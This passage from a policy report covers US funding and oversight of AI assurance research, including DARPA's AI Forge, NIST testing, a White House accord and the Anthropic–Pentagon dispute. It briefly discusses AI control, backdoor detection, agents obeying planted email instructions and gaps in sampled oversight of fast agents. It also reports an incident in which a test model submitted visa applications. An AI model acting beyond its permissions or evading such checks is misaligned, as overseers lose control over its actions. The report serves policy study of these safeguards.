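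The centre could also help to get working methods into use. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, to support evaluation when the government buys AI for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI tools. A compulsory test of resistance to planted instructions, for instance, would encourage developers to adopt the defences that DARPA's performers invent.

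### The White House accord

In August 2026, before the accord, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review new frontier models, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Researchers therefore cannot check which models the framework covers or what thresholds the government uses, so they may develop tests that the reviewers do not need.

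On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

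The accord does not appear to commit the companies to fund research or to open their models to universities. It will probably affect research through the auditors, who will soon need reliable methods. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The comment period on the centre's uplift guidance runs for almost eight weeks after that date, so the first auditors may have to work without a final version.

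The accord also encourages companies to meet and agree on safety standards, which is partly the centre's job. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, warned that nobody would trust the six companies if they defined safety and chose who judged it. He expected them to form a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. He proposed that a national laboratory or a federally funded research centre, such as Sandia or the Software Engineering Institute, link this organisation to the national security agencies to help it decide what to measure. Sandia and the Institute both helped NIST test TrojAI's detectors, so they have relevant experience, but a new intermediary could duplicate the centre's work.

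### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is the accord's main overseer. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

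The Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that at its first official meeting the Force agreed to commission the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks, and did not discuss new laws or rules. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which overlaps with AI Forge's work on control and on tracing failures.

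Michael is also building a system through which companies will warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This could help research because university teams rarely see detailed records of failures in the most advanced systems. The Force has already dealt with an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. A full record of the model's actions could help a team working on failure attribution, but the Force does not seem to have promised researchers access to such records.

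The Force has announced no research budget. It may still influence research spending, because Clayton's office includes IARPA and Michael's oversees DARPA. None of the four leaders comes from NSF, which funds civilian science, or the Commerce Department, which contains NIST. The defence and intelligence research funders are therefore more directly represented in the group than NSF or NIST's testing centre.

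### The Energy Department's Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, has far more money than the NIST centre, but its purpose is to use AI for science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists 12 large projects worth a total of $159 million, or about $13 million each. They include simulating a fusion device, designing enzymes and finding better ways to extract rare-earth elements. None of the awards appears to be mainly about assurance.

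The department's laboratories could still use assurance research. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, leads a project to design and run particle accelerators autonomously. Accelerator operators will want evidence that the software recognises unfamiliar conditions and stays within safe limits before they let it control such expensive equipment.

### Whether the law fixes the division

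No law appears to require that DARPA and NSF fund the research and the centre do the testing. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directs agencies that the House Science Committee (2026) oversees, and DARPA is not one of them. The centre still has no basis in law, so the administration can easily change its name and duties.

In June 2026 the committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, considered the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. On the same day, the committee approved bills under which NIST would track flaws in AI systems and NSF would support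 training for people who could build trustworthy ones. These bills broadly follow the existing division of work but do not require it.

Three newer proposals, the draft SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would change testing much more by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two would rely on independent organisations. A regulator that also funded research would face a greater conflict of interest than the present centre, because it could require companies to use methods it had paid for.

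The SAFE AI Act would also let the centre require "meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Inspectors would need good ways to measure both, so the bill would increase demand for the kind of research DARPA is funding. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, about long enough for one round of AI Forge projects.

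## Who would do the research and who would manage it

Inspectors, auditors and federal buyers all need researchers to invent better methods. In AI Forge's first cycle, only US universities and military academies could lead that work. AI companies have better access to models, defence contractors have more experience of government contracts, and a few non-profit laboratories specialise in the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

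### Universities and the alternatives

Universities have specialists in many fields, from cryptography to psychology, and their researchers are usually free to publish unwelcome results. But companies hire many of the people universities train. The Computing Research Association found that about 61% of new computing doctoral graduates from 63 departments went into industry in 2025, counting only those whose jobs were known.

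Some leading universities are also missing from AI Forge. The 129 institutions that GovSignals lists include Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, but not Stanford, Princeton or the University of Washington. Researchers at the missing universities can still take part, because a partner university does not have to belong to the forum.

A frontier AI company can do experiments that no university can afford, such as changing how it trains its next model and comparing the results. But it also has to sell that model, so it has a reason to stop investigating when a finding would delay the release. Outsiders can't repeat the company's experiments without the model's weights. In AI Forge, a company can join a university's team only with Riverside Research's approval.

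Non-profit safety laboratories have some of the most relevant experience. Redwood Research, for instance, helped develop AI control in the narrower sense that safety researchers use. These laboratories don't sell AI models, but they may depend on AI companies for early access and on a few donors for their income. Most are small, and a government contract brings accounting, security and reporting duties that a large university has offices to handle.

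LawZero, which won a grant from Britain's Alignment Project, could not have led an AI Forge project. A non-profit could apparently join one as a subcontractor or consultant. Its funding would then pass through Riverside Research and the university, and it might have to accept conditions from both. Non-profit researchers have published little about working under such contracts, though some people in the alignment field have welcomed AI Forge as a way to get their research into government and military systems.

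Defence contractors are used to such conditions, and they know the armed forces' equipment. GARD's division of labour, in which companies mostly tested the universities' defences, was probably sensible. But a contractor that hopes to sell an AI system to the armed forces has little reason to publish evidence that similar systems are easy to fool.

AI Forge's strictest exclusion applies to national laboratories, federally funded research centres and university-affiliated research centres, which do long-term work for government sponsors. They may not join a team even as partners. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Johns Hopkins belong to the forum, but the centres they run (the Software Engineering Institute, Lincoln Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory, respectively) cannot take part. Two of these three centres helped NIST test TrojAI's detectors. In its June request for information, DARPA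 had even asked universities about their agreements with affiliated centres that could help with large computations. One advantage of the exclusion is that, if DARPA asked them to, these centres could test the projects' results without having a stake in them.

| Performer | Models and computing | Main skill | Threat to independence | Government contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Limited without companies' help | Theory and new methods | Reliance on credits from companies they study | Experienced, but legal review can be slow |
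| Frontier AI companies | The best | Training and running large models | Products to sell | Some have little experience |
| Non-profit safety laboratories | Depends on companies | Control, deception and hidden goals | Reliance on donors and on access from companies | Few staff to handle them |
| Defence contractors | Limited, but they know military equipment | Testing and integration | Defence customers | Very experienced |
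| Federally funded centres | Secure facilities, but few leading models of their own | Testing for government users | Government sponsors | Long-term agreements |

### Contracts and licences

DARPA wants universities to sign subcontracts quickly. In its June request, it asked about signing them within 30 days and gave intellectual property and limits on publication as examples of terms that slow lawyers down. The published answers to first-cycle applicants set no 30-day deadline, but they advise teams with members at several universities to have the subcontracts between them ready. If the lead university took 30 days to sign with Riverside Research and another 30 to sign with a partner, the full team could not start for two months.

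The entry requirements are fairly light. A university does not need an existing federal contract to join, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. It must use basic cybersecurity measures to protect information about its contract, but it can apply while it is still putting them in place. The professor leading a project must spend at least 20% of their working time on it throughout the 12 months.

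DARPA also wanted a single reply from each university in June, approved by its head of research or an equivalent official. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* describes how its research office prepared a reply by asking people across the campus about their expertise, facilities and past work. The later limit is one application per university, but a professor can co-lead another university's application without using up their own university's place. A group that is not selected on its own campus could therefore join another university's bid.

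The intellectual property terms are stricter. DARPA told universities not to reply if they were unwilling to share their inventions with the forum's other members. It suggested the MIT License, a short and permissive open-source licence. The first cycle instead encouraged Apache 2.0 and allowed equivalent licences with the government's approval.

The MIT License and Apache 2.0 both let anyone use, change and sell the software. Apache 2.0 also gives users a licence to the contributors' patents on their contributions, while the MIT License doesn't mention patents. If a university patented a way of detecting backdoors and released the code under Apache 2.0, a company could build that code into a product without fearing that the university would later sue over the patent.

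Universities would give up some possible income, though few research tools earn much. The public would gain more from open licences than from sharing among members alone, because researchers outside the forum could check the results. The terms may be awkward for a company that joins a team, since the published code could reveal how its model works. Teams also have to declare any earlier inventions they plan to use, including those not openly licensed.

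### Whom the citizenship rule excludes

In June, DARPA expected to limit all "key personnel", including important researchers as well as project leaders, to US citizens and permanent residents. The first cycle's rule covered only leaders and co-leaders, so someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, could be a project's technical lead. But only a leader or co-leader may present at Pitch Day, so the person who knows the method best might have to leave the pitch to a colleague.

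Foreign researchers make up most of the next generation in the field. According to *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, an annual report from NSF's statistics centre (NCSES), people on temporary visas earned 61% of US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. Citizens and permanent residents earned 1,103, which implies about 1,700 for visa holders. CRA reports a similar share among current students, with non-residents making up 66% of computer science doctoral students whose residency status was known in 2025. The true share could be from 57% to 71%, depending on the status of the rest. Neither source separates AI from other computing.

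These percentages overstate the rule's direct effect, because students rarely lead projects and many foreign graduates later become permanent residents. A better estimate would cover people about five years after their doctorate, when some are junior professors. Suppose 100 people graduate, 61 of them on temporary visas. NCSES (2025) found that 73% of visa holders who earned science and engineering doctorates from 2017 to 2019 still lived in the United States in 2023. At that rate, about 45 of the 61 would stay. If the other 39 graduates all stayed, there would be 84 possible project leaders. If half of the 45 still had no green card, the rule would exclude about 22 of the 84, or 27%.

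The share could be higher among people who want to be professors. NAFSA, an association for international education, describes a survey of doctoral students in engineering and computer science. When they began their studies, 45% of the international students had found research professorships very attractive, compared with 28% of the domestic students. The last column of the table applies these rates to the same 84 people.

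| Foreign graduates in the US still without a green card | Share of all 84 that the rule excludes | Share of those attracted to professorships that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 27% | 32% |
| 75% | 40% | 49% |

The first column is a guess, and it probably varies a lot by nationality. Nearly half of the visa holders who earned US doctorates in 2023 came from China or India, according to the title of NCSES's *Nearly Half of 2023 U.S. Doctorate Recipients with Temporary Visas* (2025). US law limits how many green cards go to people from any one country each year, so applicants from these two countries often wait for years. Senior professors have had more time to get a green card, so the rule should affect them much less.

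Students and postdocs on visas can work on a project, but they need the government's approval to take part in the pitch stage. Every foreign team member, including permanent residents, who are allowed to lead projects, has to provide a written justification, a form and two identity documents. If a professor chose three doctoral students at random from those in CRA's figures, the chance that all three were US residents would be about 4%, so nearly every team will have to do this paperwork or choose its members to avoid it.

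DARPA does not seem to have explained the rule publicly. Controlling access to officials and data is a better justification than protecting the results, because the projects are fundamental research and DARPA wants open licences. Project leaders may deal with national security officials, and Marge's diagram of the forum includes "operationally-relevant data". But a funder can also check directly for risky foreign ties. IARPA reviews what applicants disclose and decides how much risk they pose. It also requires universities that receive more than $50 million a year to certify that they have a policy on foreign talent recruitment. Judging individuals this way takes more work than applying a citizenship rule, but it would let AI Forge consider an otherwise eligible junior professor who faces a long wait for a green card.

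### Finding a programme manager

The manager of a programme like AI Forge has to judge claims in several fields. If a team reports that its defence stops 95% of attacks, the manager should ask whether the attackers knew how the defence worked. If another team says it has found the neurons behind a model's answer, the manager should ask what happens when the team replaces those neurons' activity with their activity on a different question. Both checks have overturned results that looked convincing. The manager also needs to know what military users want and which contract terms a university is likely to accept.

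Few people know all of this, which is a good reason to share the decisions with a Governing Council. NSF could fill some of the gaps, but it is also short of staff.

DARPA and NSF both recruit scientists for limited terms. NSF borrows many of its programme officers from universities under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and DARPA can do the same. Borrowed officers remain university employees, usually keep their salaries and can return to their laboratories afterwards. The law covers universities, state and local governments and some non-profits, but not ordinary companies, which helps explain why DARPA usually requires company employees to resign.

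Pay is another obstacle. The federal maximum is about $250,000 a year, so a senior researcher who earns $750,000 at an AI company, including shares, would give up at least $1 million by spending two years at DARPA. A professor who earns $200,000 might lose nothing. The government is therefore more likely to attract managers from universities and its own laboratories, and they may never have worked on a leading model.

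Banerjee and Aarne's idea of part-time posts would make the job more affordable for company researchers, but it would create a conflict of interest. A manager who worked for an AI company three days a week could hardly be neutral about a project that might embarrass the company or help its rivals. Owning shares causes a similar problem for full-time managers. Federal law generally bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances. A manager with shares in a company that supplies models to AI Forge might have to sell the shares, stay out of some decisions or get a waiver.

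### Company staff as reviewers

The government can get some of the expertise it lacks by asking company employees to review research plans. For example, DARPA planned to show companies in the forum the universities' June replies for "technical review". It warned universities to leave out confidential information they were not authorised to share. This reduces the risk that a company will take an idea, but the replies could still help companies find people to hire.

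It is less clear whether company employees will also review funding applications. GovSignals describes the Governing Council making the selections and does not mention companies. Marge's diagram, however, lists "project selection" together with "company liaisons".

Suppose a university proposes to test whether one company's AI agent obeys instructions planted in emails. A reviewer from that company might call the test unrealistic because a bad result would put off buyers. A reviewer from a competitor might praise the proposal for the same reason. Either reviewer could still be right about the science, but a council without its own experts would find it hard to judge whether they were.

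DARPA's usual limits on outside specialists would offer some protection. AI Forge could apply them and ask companies only practical questions, such as whether an experiment would work on their systems and how much computing power it would need. Company employees could also stay out of reviews involving their own products or a competitor's. But a proposal to study several leading models could disqualify employees of nearly all the companies, so the council would still need experts who work for none of them.

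## What changes when defence pays for safety research

The sponsor decides what the research is for before reviewers read any proposals, and in AI Forge the purpose is national security. DARPA's guide for applicants argues that companies neglect the military's problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. DARPA also hopes the programme will help "steer the broader AI community" towards work the armed forces need.

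### How a military sponsor shapes the questions

The guide calls for systems that can act "at a pace that exceeds traditional human oversight". Applicants therefore have to work out how to supervise fast systems rather than whether the armed forces should slow them down. DARPA suggests, for example, holding only high-stakes actions for approval and checking the rest later or by sampling.

Suppose an agent that defends a military network takes 50 actions a second, and a person needs 10 seconds to check one. Checking every action would keep 500 people busy at all times. If one action in 10,000 is high-stakes, there are 18 of these an hour, and one person can check them in three minutes. But the agency then depends on software to recognise which actions are high-stakes. If the software misses 1% of them, a high-stakes action could go ahead unchecked about every five and a half hours.

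DARPA also wants to prevent leaks by agents that work across several classification levels. For example, an agent might read a secret report about mines in a strait and then plan a supply ship's route for an unclassified schedule. Even if the schedule doesn't mention the mines, anyone who notices the detour may guess that they are there. A traditional security rule gives every output the highest classification of anything that went into it:

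level(output) = max(level(input₁), …, level(input*ₙ*))

This rule is safe, but an agent that had read 1,000 public documents and one secret one could produce only secret documents. To relax the rule, researchers would have to show that the secret report had not influenced the route. DARPA wants containment that does not make the agent less effective in its mission, so the strict rule alone would not be enough.

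The sponsor's influence is clearest in the challenge on continual learning, where DARPA assumes that the military benefits outweigh the risks but does not compare them. A bank, by contrast, might reasonably decide that its fraud detector should learn only from data its staff have inspected. An AI Forge team could publish evidence that every defence it tried had failed, but a proposal to study whether the armed forces should use continual learning at all would not address the challenge.

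### Which problems are particular to war

Most of the challenges have a civilian version, although war usually makes them harder.

| Problem | Civilian version | What war adds |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | A fraudster alters web pages that an AI company collects | An intelligence service that can prepare for years and needs no profit |
| Leaks between classification levels | A law firm's agent works for two clients with opposing interests | Secrets that can cost lives, and evidence that outsiders may not see |
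| Learning from hostile data | Spammers gradually mislead a spam filter | Decoys, and little time to inspect new data |
| Actions too fast for people to check | Software trades shares or balances a power grid | Decisions to use force |
| Groups with compromised agents | A hacker takes over some of a warehouse's robots | Captured drones and jammed communications |
| Distinguishing soldiers from civilians | None | Opponents who disguise themselves, and the laws of war |

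The case for defence funding is strongest for the last column. Marge says that national security requires "verifiable trust under fire" and that the market will not provide it on its own. The argument is weaker for the civilian versions, because banks and power companies lose money when their systems fail. Their needs could still justify public research, but a civilian agency could fund it.

### The advantages of defence money

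Defence currently has a more dependable budget than NSF, whose budget the administration wants to cut by more than half. Military users also face real opponents, so they have good reason to ask what happens when an attacker adapts.

Defence funders can also buy the results. In July 2025 the Pentagon's chief AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). One contract at the full $200 million would pay for 133 AI Forge projects at the first-cycle funding limit. A customer that large could require companies to pass a test developed through the research.

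Universities also cite the military's interest to defend basic research. Pyati argues in *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense* that decades of such research underlie the six technologies the Pentagon made its priorities in November 2025. But a sponsor that values research for its military use can withdraw funding when that use seems too distant.

### The Mansfield restrictions and Strategic Computing

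The growth of AI research depended largely on public money, most of it from DARPA and other defence bodies, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In 1969 Congress adopted the Mansfield provision, which, according to The Portal Wiki, limited defence research money to work with a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Senator Mike Mansfield thought that civilian agencies such as NSF should pay for general science.

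Congress loosened the wording a year later, but histories of AI often cite a further restriction in 1973 that limited DARPA to funding work with direct military applications. In the mid-1970s George Heilmeier, whose list of questions DARPA still uses, pressed AI researchers to explain how their work would help the armed forces. Historians disagree about how much damage this did. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s despite its setbacks. The pressure therefore seems to have changed what researchers worked on and how they described it more than it shrank the field.

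Military goals brought funding back in 1983. Over the next ten years, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion on chips, computer design and AI. To win support, DARPA tied the research to a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) call Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, a "visionary" and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, a "salesman".

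The demonstrations gave researchers a clear goal, but also created deadlines and expectations that AI could not meet. DARPA cut back the AI work in the late 1980s, and the programme never produced the general machine intelligence it was meant to create. Its research on self-driving vehicles did help later projects. The National Research Council's *Lessons From History* (1999) makes the general point that projects regarded as failures can still make lasting contributions to knowledge.

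AI Forge's one-year projects limit the losses from a similar disappointment, but researchers are still under pressure to promise something a military user will recognise. Mansfield expected NSF to support the science that defence gave up, but NSF now faces large cuts, which leaves less civilian funding as an alternative. A group interested in the basic theory of deception in AI may therefore have to present its work as a way to protect a mission.

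### Objections and replies

Secrecy is a smaller problem in AI Forge than its defence funding might suggest. According to GovSignals, all the work must qualify as "fundamental research", which a 1985 presidential directive defines as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The programme also favours open-source licences. However, DARPA asked universities in June whether they could support classified research or handle sensitive unclassified information. It didn't explain why, but the answers could help it plan later work.

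Secrecy is more likely once an agency adopts a method. If the army tests a published defence on a real vehicle and finds three attacks that still work, it has good reason to classify them. The researchers who invented the defence may never learn why it failed, and a hospital using the same defence may not find out that it is vulnerable. Publishing everything is also risky, because a hostile army can download a defence and look for weaknesses in it.

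Another objection is that the citizenship rule keeps many foreign researchers from leading projects. DARPA already reviews the security risks of senior and key people on fundamental research funded through its grants and cooperative agreements. It could replace the citizenship rule with similar reviews for AI Forge's subcontracts.

A more serious objection is that reliable AI makes weapons easier to field. Suppose commanders use targeting software 1,000 times and it has a 2% error rate, so it makes 20 mistakes. Researchers then halve the error rate, but commanders trust the software more and use it 3,000 times, so it makes 30. Whether this is worse depends on what would have happened in the additional 2,000 cases. If people would have made those decisions with a 3% error rate, the improvement prevents 50 mistakes overall. If there would have been no attacks, it leads to 10 more mistakes.

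Supporters can reply that the armed forces already use AI. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military said people made the final decisions. On this view, refusing to improve the tools would leave soldiers and civilians with worse ones. This is a good argument for making existing systems safer, but a weaker one for research that removes the main obstacle to a new kind of weapon. The funder could ask applicants which their project would do.

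Defence money can also lead researchers to neglect risks outside the battlefield. A system that helped a government spy on its own citizens could fully meet DARPA's definition of AI control. AI Forge is broader than a weapons programme because NSF has a role in it and the guide includes deception and misaligned goals. Even so, researchers cannot use better sandboxes or tests to decide whose intentions an AI system should serve.

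### The dispute with Anthropic

This question led to a conflict between the Department of War and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

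On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier over dangers such as sabotage. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

Each side had an argument about trust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Amodei also argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Michael replied publicly that the law already restricted the disputed uses and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing" (Buntz, 2026, *Can your lab still use Claude?*). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon, arguing that commanders cannot plan properly if a supplier reserves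 control over lawful uses of an essential system.

A trusted test of the kind AI Forge seeks would have given both sides evidence about Claude's reliability, which could have narrowed part of the disagreement. It would not have settled the argument about surveillance or about who should decide. If the research succeeds, it will also weaken Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, which critics of defence funding fear.

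The courts have disagreed about the label. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a designation under a separate law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request.

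The limits of interpretability became part of the legal argument. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If officials can exclude a supplier partly because nobody fully understands its model, they could use the same reasoning against any AI company in the forum.

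The immediate difficulty for researchers is access to Claude. Hegseth's original order barred military contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic, and Buntz reported that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could still use Claude even to summarise papers. The California court rejected that ban, but the designation the appeals court upheld covers purchases for the department. Neither DARPA nor Riverside Research appears to have said publicly whether AI Forge teams may study Claude. Without access, the teams could not check whether their methods work on a leading developer's models.

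The dispute could also make companies less candid. Michael, whose office oversees DARPA, negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo justifying its designation. A company that tells AI Forge how its model fails might reasonably fear that officials will use the information in a contract dispute. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, told the Associated Press that the government's actions had created "substantial business uncertainty". Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

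Other companies have nevertheless kept working with the department. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Some relations with Anthropic also continue. The California court noted that the government was discussing work with the company on its Mythos model, and Anthropic's chief executive signed the White House accord four days after the appeals ruling. DARPA could make cooperation easier by promising in writing that purchasing officials will not see what companies disclose for research, except in cases of urgent danger.
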